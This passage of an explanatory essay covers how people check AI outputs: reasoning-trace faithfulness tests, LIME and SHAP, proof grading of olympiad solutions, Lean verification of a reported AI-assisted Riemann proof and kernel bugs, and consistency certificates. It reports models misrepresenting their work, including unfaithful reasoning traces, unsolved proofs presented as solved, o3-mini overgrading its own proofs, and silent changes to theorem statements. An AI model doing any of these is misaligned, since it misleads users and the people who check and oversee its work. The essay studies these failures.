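Other tests avoid hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for inconsistencies, such as a model answering yes to two contradictory questions and changing its reasoning to fit each answer. Some researchers cut a trace short or insert a mistake to see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the later steps probably had little effect on it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes work on "performative" traces, in which the model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer. Researchers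 can also compare a trace with activity inside the model, though Sun warns that a match with a few internal signals doesn't fully explain what caused the answer.

Mayne and colleagues instead test whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Suppose a model judges that a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then predicts the first one's verdict on a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. Their measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

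gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the explanations remove 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%, of the errors. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, this reduction ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations that other models wrote for the same answers helped less, even when those models were stronger. This is good evidence that a model's explanations draw on some information about its own criteria and are not merely plausible stories.

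But in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between carrying on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to carry on, citing a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

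An explanation can help predict a model's outputs and still misreport their cause. If a model judges people's income by their occupation but its explanation mentions education, the explanation may predict the model's judgments well because occupation and education usually go together. Tests also give different results on whether larger models are more faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their verdict on it would change. Success rose by 12 points with each doubling in model size, whereas Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend among proprietary models. Anyone who calls a model "faithful" should therefore say which test they mean.

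Developers don't yet make such comparisons easy. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish some results but use different methods.

### Motivating and normative reasons

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) think the search for a machine's real reasons is largely a mistake. They use a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John gives blood because he thinks he has a contagious disease and knows that the blood service will test for it. That explains what he did but doesn't justify it, because he could have seen his doctor without putting anyone at risk.

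They direct their criticism at post hoc explanation, which uses a second, simpler procedure to account for a complex model's output after the fact. Two methods are especially popular:

- **LIME** fits a simple linear model around a single case. If a bank's model refuses Steve a loan, LIME finds a linear formula that would refuse him too, and uses its weights to say how much more income he would have needed. The formula for Stacey may have different weights, because a straight line can touch a curve at one point but can't follow it everywhere.
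- **SHAP** divides a prediction among the inputs, as friends might divide a taxi fare. If Alice books first, the ride costs $10 and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob books first, it costs $15 and adding Alice costs $5. Averaging what each person adds gives Alice a share of $7.50 and Bob $12.50.

Babic and colleagues argue that these methods are supposed to provide motivating reasons but instead produce a rationalisation. The methods also don't reliably provide normative reasons, because a technical approximation doesn't track what is morally relevant. They argue that people affected by a decision need a justification, and that a model that is both reliable and justifiable deserves trust even if nobody can explain it.

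Much of their argument relies on three examples. Doctors trust paracetamol because of clinical evidence and the institutions behind it, although researchers still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. An appeal court reviews the reasons in a trial judge's opinion and doesn't try to find out what actually led the judge to the decision. Knowing exactly how a system works can also reduce trust in it. They imagine a transparent and otherwise fair program for allocating donated organs that lowers a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car.

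The paracetamol case is convincing, and it supports the earlier conclusion that a good record can justify belief. The comparison with an appeal court works well for the sound but unfaithful sum, because a reader can assess the sum on its merits. But Babic and colleagues concede in a footnote that evidence of a bribe, which is a motivating reason, would matter on appeal. It matters because a trial judge has discretion, for instance over which witness to believe, and the appeal court mostly trusts those judgements.

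Learning that a red sports car affected a hospital program's ranking of patients for an operation lowers trust in the program, and rightly so, because it exposes a real fault. If the hospital had instead told a rejected patient that others in the queue were more likely to survive the operation, that could have been true and a respectable reason for the ranking, but it would have hidden the car's effect. GPT-5.2's principle about active measures is similar. It would be a defensible reason for either choice to carry on, but the model did not apply it when the sexes changed.

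Babic and colleagues offer a partial answer by proposing to examine the pattern of outcomes as well as single decisions. In another of their examples, an organ queue puts 50 older white patients in poor health ahead of 50 younger Black patients in good health, and they doubt that anyone could justify the result. Comparing many outcomes could also expose the sports car rule if investigators thought to record what patients drive, which a faithful report would prompt them to do.

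Their justifications are also mostly moral, about who should get a kidney or a loan, and they want people to write them because machines are poor at settling conflicts between values. That worry applies less to factual outputs, because a correct sum is a reason to believe the 1.9% figure whether a person or a machine wrote it.

### Better reports or no reports

To make stated reasons more faithful, *Position* (2026) proposes training models to be consistent with their own explanations. If an applicant's debts are decisive according to the trace, the trainers change the debts and check whether the model's decision changes as the trace implies. Training could change either the explanation or the behaviour to make the two match, and either change would help an applicant who acts on the stated reason. It would do less to expose a factor missing from the trace, because the trainers vary the factors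 that are decisive according to the trace.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, would discourage people from asking models for reasons and have AI literacy courses warn against it. They would still let developers use reasoning traces internally to improve accuracy and moderate outputs.

They argue that text in the form of "first I considered, then I concluded" makes a system look like a thinker. People defer to it when they also believe it knows better than they do, since they wouldn't let just any thinking person calculate a drug dose. Lack and colleagues cite a study in which some clinicians who saw explanations that contradicted medical facts responded that "the model must know something I don't".

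More faithful explanations wouldn't satisfy them. A model could faithfully explain a wrong answer, and they know of no evidence that this would lead users to reject it. A clinician also has to combine the output with other evidence about the patient, and no account of the model's workings can replace that judgment. They would rather rely on clinical studies of what happens when doctors use the system, as with a new drug.

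This is a strong argument against substituting a trace for testing, but a weaker one for withholding reasons from everybody. Lack and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on deference outside medicine is largely anecdotal. They also cite an experiment on diagnosing skin conditions in which explanations made lay people more likely to follow the machine's advice, while experienced doctors better resisted its mistakes. The user studies discussed earlier found that traces had some benefit for readers judging correct answers. Discouraging people from asking for reasons makes most sense when they have no way to check those reasons.

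### Grading answers and grading arguments

A test graded only on final answers can't distinguish the doubling method from Bayes' rule if 2% counts as correct. By early 2025, leading models did about as well as top human contestants in mathematics competitions that required only a numerical answer. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. Each model tried every problem four times, and experienced competitors graded each proof out of 7.

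The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%, and seven of the 11 scored below 5%. The problems were harder than those in the answer-only contests, which partly explains the low scores, but the graders also found many bad arguments. Some solutions treated crucial steps as trivial, and others checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern always held. Checking small cases often gives the right number but doesn't prove it. In another solution, the model QwQ correctly deduced that all even numbers solved the problem, but gave its final answer as just 2.

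Almost all of the models' outputs presented the problem as solved, whereas human contestants usually know when they haven't solved one. Machine graders were little help. Even with a marking scheme and a correct solution, o3-mini gave its own proofs an average total of 19.5 points, while human graders gave them 0.9.

Scores rose quickly, and in July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that former medallists, not the olympiad's own graders, marked OpenAI's solutions. The mathematician Emily Riehl pointed out in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that none of five models already on sale had produced a completely correct solution.

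A year later, Chen reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026) that a model from the Chinese company RedNote had scored a perfect 42. Only seven of the 666 human contestants matched it. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) used a stricter scheme on the same problems, giving 7 points for a complete proof and nothing if an essential step was missing. Claude Fable 5 still solved all six. The 2025 results therefore no longer indicate what the best models can prove.

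Models can also be much more honest about what they haven't proved. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) asks models to prove statements that recent research has shown to be false. A response scores 0 for claiming a proof, 1 for changing the statement without saying so, 2 for admitting failure and 3 for saying that the statement is false. On the August 2026 set, GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved a false statement. On a separate set of questions with definite answers, it presented every wrong answer as a guess.

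Not every leading model is as careful. A model that always admitted failure would earn 66.7% of the available points. On the October set, GPT-6.1 Sol earned 80.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 earned 77.8%, but the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro earned 58.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon earned only 39.8%. Gemini's average is so low that at least 40% of its responses must have scored 0 or 1. When a model with that record offers a proof of a new theorem, its confidence is weak evidence that the theorem is true.

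## Machine-checked proof

A model's output can sometimes include better evidence than the model's confidence. Suppose a model's output states that 8,051 is composite, meaning that it is the product of two smaller whole numbers, and gives the factors 83 and 97. You can verify this with one multiplication. That check proves the claim whether the model searched for the factors, remembered them or guessed them, and even if it is wrong about most other numbers.

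A certificate is evidence that comes with an output and lets others check it without trusting its producer. The factors of 8,051, which are 83 and 97, are an example. Certificates are most useful when they are much easier to check than to find. Checking these factors takes one multiplication, while finding them by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions, and the gap widens quickly as numbers grow.

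Some claims have less convenient certificates. If the claim is that 8,053 is prime, there is no pair of factors to check, and a reader who doesn't know a faster method has to divide by all 24 primes up to 89. Shorter certificates exist for large primes, but they take some number theory to follow. The model's failure to find a factor proves that 8,053 is prime only if it tried all 24.

### How a proof checker works

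A formal proof is a certificate for a theorem. It spells out every step, including those that journal proofs leave to a trained reader, so that a program called a proof checker can test each one against fixed rules. Lean is the most popular system for writing formal proofs. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that software was correct (Computational Complexity blog, 2026). Its users have since built Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that has about 2.5 million lines, according to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026).

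Lean treats each statement as a type. Types are the categories that programming languages use to stop a program from, say, adding a date to a price. A proof of a statement is an object of that type, and a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If you give the function a proof of C instead, the types don't match and the checker rejects the step. A long proof is a large expression built from many applications of functions like this one.

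Hardly anyone writes such expressions by hand. Authors use tactics, which are programs that search for the steps, and increasingly they use language models. Lecture notes from MIT call this "untrusted search", because a mistake in the search produces an expression that fails the type check. People have to trust only the kernel, the small program that does the checking.

Mathematicians wanted the reassurance of machine-checked proof before machines could write proofs for them. Computational Complexity describes how Thomas Hales wanted to convince the world of his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, and how Peter Scholze wanted to convince himself of one of his own proofs.

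### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which starts from the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … and extends it to other complex numbers s. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every other zero has real part ½. Thousands of published results assume this conjecture, which would imply that the best standard estimate of how many primes there are up to x is never off by much more than √x.

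On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a short note saying that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The proof also covered the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are used to study the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. He released Lean code but no paper. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that volunteers counted 175,187 files, about 17 million lines and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Alpöge said that he hadn't mastered large parts of the argument.

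In his note, he said a prose draft was more than 250,000 pages long. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted this figure was a joke and the actual length was 60,000 pages. At 50 pages a day, reading it would take more than three years.

### Four questions about a Lean proof

The Lean and Mathlib communities took one day to reach a verdict on the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expresses "full confidence" in the proof and certifies that both it and its statement are correct. They applied four criteria that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published eight days earlier in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Buzzard was writing about OpenAI's October release of 722 mathematics papers, around 45% of which came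 with some Lean code.

| Question | What could be wrong otherwise | What people did for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal one? | The code proves a different theorem | Experts vetted Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis |
| Does the code compile? | The code is broken | Dozens of people compiled it |
| Does the code prove the theorem as stated? | A redefined term or an extra axiom makes the proof easy | Two programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement, and an audit listed the axioms |
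| Does the code exploit a bug in the kernel? | The kernel accepted an invalid step | Several other checkers tested the same proof |

A proof assistant's kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches the intended theorem. Buzzard gives the example of a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

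That kind of mistake does little harm, because a sound kernel will not accept a proof of a false statement. A mistake that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. If a slip restricted Fermat's Last Theorem to values of n both at least 3 and at most 2, the theorem would apply to no numbers and its proof would be trivial. The polished medical answer had a similar fault, since its 99% was the right answer to a different question.

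Mismatches between a paper and its Lean code are common enough to matter. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, Buzzard found around 38 where the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI hadn't said that it did.) One of those papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4.

Sometimes even the statement of a theorem is too long to check easily. The company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the crucial definitions, and thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's code proved it. The proof is good evidence that the definitions don't leave out a group, since leaving one out would make the theorem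 false. It is weaker evidence against a definition that covers too many groups, because that would make the theorem easier to prove.

The Riemann hypothesis was a much easier case. Its statement was already in Mathlib and takes two lines: if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of s is ½. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, from a website written by instances of a language model, tests the statement without each exception. Without the one for trivial zeros, −2 would be a counterexample. The exception for 1 is there because every function in Lean has a value everywhere, so Mathlib's zeta function has one at 1, where the mathematical function has none. That value happens to be about −0.977. An early version of the statement lacked this exception, and would have been false if the arbitrary value had been 0.

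Compiling the code answers the second question, but it can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for anything until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Successful compilation is also weak evidence on its own, because Lean will compile a file with the placeholder "sorry" in place of a proof. A text search of the Riemann code found no such placeholders.

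The third question matters because Lean lets authors define their own terms and notation. A library of 17 million lines could end with a familiar-looking statement that doesn't have its usual meaning. To rule this out, the community wrote a separate challenge file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorem without proving it. Two independent programs, Comparator and a comparison mode of the checker con-leche, found that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

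Authors can also add axioms, and an axiom that contradicts the others makes it possible to prove anything. Rute (2025) gave the rule of thumb that each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. Alpöge's theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. One treats logically equivalent statements as equal, another lets you pick an object once you know that one exists, and the third lets you treat related objects as the same when you group them.

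Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how the site's agents asked the four questions about 26 of the site's own Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26 files. But thirteen statements on the site went beyond what the files proved, and two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. Eight theorems also depended on an axiom that, according to the site's pages, they didn't use. Checking only whether a kernel accepted the proofs would have missed all of these problems.

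### When the kernel is wrong

The fourth question had become urgent that summer because of an invalid "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Ramana Kumar published the "disproof" on 25 July 2026, having produced it in Lean with AI assistance. Both Lean's kernel and an independent checker called nanoda accepted it.

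De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the cause was a bug in how the kernel handled certain nested types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The kernel builds an extra type to deal with such definitions, and in some cases part of the original definition dropped out before the kernel had checked it. An invalid expression in that part could lead to a proof of a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so someone could have used the bug to "prove" both the Collatz conjecture and its negation. The developers had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the bug with a short demonstration.

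Nanoda did check the part that the kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug in an older version let this expression through. Nanoda's developers had already fixed that bug, so Kumar's proof passed only because the copy of nanoda was a week out of date. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its code for these types was a port of the kernel's.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubts that extra checkers are worth the trouble. He knew of no independent checker that had caught an error missed by a proof assistant's kernel. He compares relying on one to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it doesn't work when you need it. De Moura replies that the disproof required a different bug in each of two programs, so independent checking still works if people keep the programs up to date. De Moura seems to have the better argument, since the current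 version of nanoda should have rejected the disproof. But lean4lean's bug shows that multiple checkers can give less protection than their number suggests, because checkers that share code can miss the same errors.

One way to make checkers more trustworthy is to test them on proofs with known faults. The Lean Kernel Arena does this, scoring each checker first on how many invalid proofs it wrongly accepts. Another is to prove that a checker works. Claude wrote a checker called con-leche and a proof of its consistency, under close supervision from Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, which develops Lean. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one.

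Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so that proof relies on the kernel. For a false theorem to slip through con-leche for this reason, the consistency proof would have to happen to depend on a bug in the kernel, and con-leche would need a matching fault. A faulty compiler could also cause errors, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Claude had a part in both con-leche and the Riemann proof, but this is less worrying because con-leche is not the only checker. Lean's official kernel and nanoda are separate programs.

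In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports having seen no AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. Others expect trouble, and *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* offers a bet that, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof of a significant result will pass Comparator and take experts at least 48 hours to catch.

### How the last checks ended

Checking the Riemann proof took several programs and a lot of computing. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) recorded the results as they came in. Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 modules one by one. Nanoda accepted the full proof in 28 minutes, and con-leche in just over three. Both checked an exported file containing only the proof, so no malicious code in the original files could interfere.

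Five modules exceeded lean4lean's default limit on computing steps and passed when Sutherland raised it. The rerun used the same rules and only allowed more computation, and Sutherland published both results. These details matter because repeating a check until something passes is often a bad sign.

By the morning of 22 November, no checker had rejected the proof, but a few runs hadn't finished. Maier lists Lean's default kernel and its "paranoid" variant, which guards against memory errors, as still running on the full export. Comparator had matched the statements but was still running its kernel checks. Buzzard had said he was waiting for that result. The previous day's joint statement had already counted the official kernel among the checkers that accepted the export, perhaps because of the module-by-module check.

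The clearest result was for a shorter version of the proof. On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, released a rewrite that included a compact edition of about 76,000 lines. According to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Comparator confirmed the next day that the compact edition proved the same five statements, and all six of its kernels accepted the proof after a five-hour run. Sutherland got the same result on other machines. For the original, Rubinstein reports that his compilation, axiom audit and checks with Lean's kernel and nanoda all finished without errors on 21 November, but he gives no final Comparator result.

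Checking the rewritten proof doesn't show that every step of the original was valid, but a theorem needs only one valid proof. The two releases use different versions of Mathlib, which leaves a small gap. Sutherland found that the top-level definitions were the same but some lower-level ones differed, and nobody had formally checked that the two versions were equivalent.

The rewriting also makes it much easier for others to repeat the check. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, whereas the compact edition takes one to two hours on an ordinary one with Mathlib already prepared. Ease of checking will matter more as proofs grow. De Moura mentions one project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says that the current way of running independent kernels won't scale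 to developments of that size.

### Does someone have to read it?

Long before language models, philosophers were arguing about proofs that nobody had read in full. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their proof relied on a computer to check well over a thousand configurations. Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians expect a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person can look over and verify all of it, but nobody could survey the computer's part of this proof.

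Tymoczko concluded that accepting the four-colour theorem meant changing the concept of proof, because part of the evidence was now the report of an experiment in which a machine ran a program and produced certain results. How far to trust the machine was ultimately a question for engineers and physicists. His argument applies even more strongly to the Riemann proof, since people could at least read the reasoning that led to the four-colour theorem's list of configurations.

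Tyler Burge replies in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998) that someone who understands a message is entitled to believe it unless they have a reason for doubt. You need your eyes to read a computer's result, but they only give you access to the message and aren't your reason for believing the theorem. You also need your eyes to read a proof on paper, and nobody thinks this makes mathematics an experimental science. Burge therefore thinks you can know a theorem from a computer and still know it a priori, meaning your justification doesn't depend on observation.

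Burge's default entitlement looks too generous for an unfamiliar machine, for the same reason that Reid's view of testimony did. Lean's users have better grounds for trusting it, including its design, its record and its agreement with other checkers. But these grounds come from experience, so Tymoczko seems right that belief in the Riemann hypothesis now rests partly on facts about machines. This doesn't necessarily make the belief less secure than one based on a proof that people have read.

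On the same day as Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann Hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours, other readers had used AI models to find problems in it and had told Vakil (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Three of OpenAI's October papers were retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code.

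De Toffoli and Duede argued in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (December 2026) that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable. They say proofs are special because they give people reasons to believe a theorem that don't depend on anyone's word, since in principle you can check a proof yourself. They accept that ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes, and that the usual explanation of why such proofs still work is that someone could formalise them. But formal proofs don't need to be intelligible, and De Toffoli and Duede think mathematicians should ask what they want from a proof.

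De Toffoli and Duede's point about checking a proof on one's own is weaker than it looks. Anyone can now rerun the check of the compact edition without trusting Alpöge, though they still have to trust the checker. The published, human-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages by many authors, and hardly anyone could check all of it alone. De Toffoli and Duede have a stronger case when they say that proofs give mathematicians ideas to discuss and use. By that standard, a proof that nobody can explain is incomplete.

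The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) makes a different objection, that no human being can reasonably claim to understand the document or be responsible for it. It adds that no mathematician can confirm with full certainty that the proof is correct, but nobody can be fully certain of a long human proof either. The association wrote this on the day of the release, before most of the checks had finished. Since then, the Lean and Mathlib communities, Sutherland and Rubinstein have vouched by name for the proof's correctness or for their own checks of it. Nobody can yet vouch for an explanation of the whole argument, although Alpöge says he intends to understand it and write it up properly.

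### Knowing that and knowing why

Multiplying 83 by 97 is enough to justify believing that 8,051 is composite, but it doesn't show why 8,051 has those factors. One explanation is that 8,051 = 90² − 7², and a² − b² always equals (a − b)(a + b). With this identity, you can also factor 8,099, which is 90² − 1², into 89 × 91 without searching.

For many purposes it is enough to know that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Papers that assumed it no longer rest on an unproved assumption, whether or not their authors can follow the proof. For example, Maier reports that people combined the new proof with an existing formalisation to get Robin's inequality, a statement about the sum of a number's divisors. Comparator had fully checked the combined result by 22 November.

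Someone who wants to extend the method to other L-functions needs to know how it works. Alpöge expects such an extension to succeed, but no one can learn how to do it from a checker's verdict. On the day the proof was released, Terence Tao ranked it and two other AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. In Torres's summary, a human-readable proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow is at one end and the Lean-only Riemann proof is at the other.

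Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that formalisation can add certainty without insight. Mathematicians had understood a proof since the 1990s. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents formalised one in eleven days, and that Buzzard, who held a five-year grant to do the same job, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but warn that a poorly run effort is more likely to do lasting damage than merely to waste resources.

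Checking can also help people understand a proof. Scholze still had "some small lingering doubts" about his own proof before Johan Commelin's team verified it, making only minor corrections. A presentation from Lean (2026) describes how the team used Lean as a guide to verify and simplify the proof without fully understanding it. They could work on one part at a time because Lean checked whether the parts still fitted together.

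People are studying the Riemann proof in a similar way. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (nasqret, 2026) divides it into 14 components and locates the difficulty in one estimate, an upper limit on certain sums over primes. Readers who want the new idea can therefore go straight to that estimate. Better-understood methods lead from it to the hypothesis, and Lean has checked that part separately, taking the estimate as an assumption. Jay also reports that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the original code, and that the rest builds the tools it needs, many of them established theories that Lean's library had never included.

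Nobody knows how long a readable proof will be. Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of prose, but this relies on the joke figure of 250,000 pages. With 60,000 pages instead, the same calculation gives about 310. That is probably far too low, because Rubinstein's unfinished guide to the zeta case is already 265 pages long and only reduces the main estimate to thirteen simpler hypotheses, each of which still needs a written proof.

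## Examining outputs when no proof or answer key exists

A proof checker can't verify a medical diagnosis or determine which of two candidates an employer should hire, and often nobody ever finds out whether the answer was right. The employer never sees how the rejected candidate would have done, and a summary of research can mislead readers for years before anyone notices. People can still look for errors in such outputs by asking the question again in different forms, comparing each claim with its source, or having a second machine produce arguments for the opposite conclusion.

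### Asking again in different forms

Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose a "reliance certificate" for recommendations between two options. It estimates a recommendation's warrant, meaning the range of situations in which it has support. All the evidence comes from a model's own answers, which makes it different from certificates such as factors and formal proofs.

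One of their examples is whether a laptop or a tablet is preferable for college students. Suppose a model recommends the laptop. There are four tiers of test:

| Tier | What changes | Example | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Nothing | The same question | 10 |
| Equivalent wording | The order of the options, "better" to "worse", or one word to a close synonym | "Which is worse for college students?" | About 4 |
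| Narrower cases | The group becomes more specific | Engineering students | 8 |
| Wider cases | The group becomes broader, or a related one replaces it | High-school students | 8 |

Any answer that implies a preference for the tablet counts as a reversal. (When the question is which is worse, "tablet" is the consistent answer.) The grade depends on where the first reversal occurs:

- **No Warrant:** the model reverses under repetition or equivalent wording.
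- **Conditional Warrant:** it passes those tests but reverses in a narrower case.
- **Basic Warrant:** it reverses only in a wider case.
- **Strong Warrant:** it never reverses.

Suppose the model always recommends the laptop in the first two tiers, but recommends the tablet for illustration students and primary-school pupils. The grade is Conditional, because illustration students are a narrower case. Someone buying for a particular student should therefore find out what the student is studying. If the model had switched only for the pupils, the grade would be Basic, and the advice would be fine for a college but not for a primary school.

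A recommendation graded No Warrant isn't necessarily wrong, since the two options may be about equally good. Vardi and Sedoc asked models whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 mini both stated 100% confidence in their answers but reversed them when the question was repeated and reworded, which a user couldn't have predicted from the stated confidence alone.

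A Strong grade means that about 30 queries produced no reversal. The model may still be somewhat inconsistent, since one that prefers the laptop 90% of the time will choose it ten times in a row with probability 0.9^10, or 35%. The rule can also be too harsh. If each of the 14 queries in the first two tiers had an independent 5% chance of a stray reply, about half of all good recommendations would get No Warrant. The certificate also records the number of reversals in each tier, which helps.

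### Do the grades mean anything?

Without an answer key, Vardi and Sedoc could only test whether the grades matched other signs of a well-supported recommendation. They first used 40 questions on subjects such as hiring and hospitality, for which specialists had set or checked the expected grades in advance. For all six models, the average grade rose or stayed level as the expected grade rose, though the trend for GPT-4.1 nano could have been due to chance. Exact matches ranged from 30% for GPT-4.1 nano to 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 25% for random matching.

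The specialists had also named the better option wherever they thought there was one. On those questions, every model recommendation graded above No Warrant matched the specialists' choice. That is encouraging, but it would be stronger evidence alongside the agreement rate for recommendations graded No Warrant.

The second test used 100 everyday questions and seven models. About 21 people answered each question, and Vardi and Sedoc measured their agreement as the difference in size between the two sides divided by the total, so a 16–4 split scores 0.6. Higher grades correlated with more human agreement for all seven models, with rank correlations from 0.15 to 0.59, six of them statistically significant. Most of this correlation came from the repetition and wording tests. The wider cases added no significant information for any model, though few recommendations got far enough for them to matter.

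Human agreement is only a rough measure, however. When asked whether coal or solar power has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy, people split 14 to 8. They also split 12 to 10 on whether an electric car or a train uses energy more efficiently per person, while two Claude models earned Strong grades on that question. The models' answers may have reflected facts that the public didn't know. In other cases, people and models might agree because the models learned a common prejudice from human writing.

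The grade also depends heavily on the model. The seven models' answers received all four grades when the question was whether labour costs or schedule delays matter more in estimating a project's cost. Vardi and Sedoc define warrant as a property of the recommendation, not of the model, so these grades can't all be right.

### When a model is consistently wrong

Consistency is a poor sign of quality in a model that makes the same mistake every time. In the opening medical example, someone who tests positive is more likely to be healthy than ill. A model that makes the polished answer's mistake will say "ill" however often anyone asks, in any wording, and for any group of patients, so its false answer will earn a Strong grade.

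A recommendation can earn a higher grade when the bias behind it is more widespread. Suppose a hiring model favours graduates of one university for no good reason. If it does so only for management jobs, its recommendation for a manager will reverse in wider cases and earn a Basic grade, but if it does so for every job, the same recommendation will hold in those cases too and earn a Strong grade.

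Vardi and Sedoc concede that a "stubborn" model could earn Strong grades for everything. They suggest testing each model on varied questions before using it, to find any that grade uniformly high or low. That would catch a model that is stubborn on every topic, but not one that is biased only on some topics, such as universities. They also found that more capable models' grades were closer to the specialists', which is reassuring but doesn't rule out a bias that capable models share.

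In Mayo's terms, these tests are not severe for this kind of error, because a biased model would probably pass them. A better test changes the factor that might be causing the bias. The employer could swap only the university names on the two CVs and see whether the recommendation changes too. In the medical case, a tester could change the prevalence from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, which makes "ill" the right answer. A model that answers "ill" both times is probably ignoring prevalence. But somebody first has to suspect that the university or the prevalence matters, and an automatic rewording tool may never change either.

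### Checking each claim against its source

When an output cites sources, readers can check it without relying on the model's consistency. They split the text into claims, then find and read the source cited for each one to see whether it supports the claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose.

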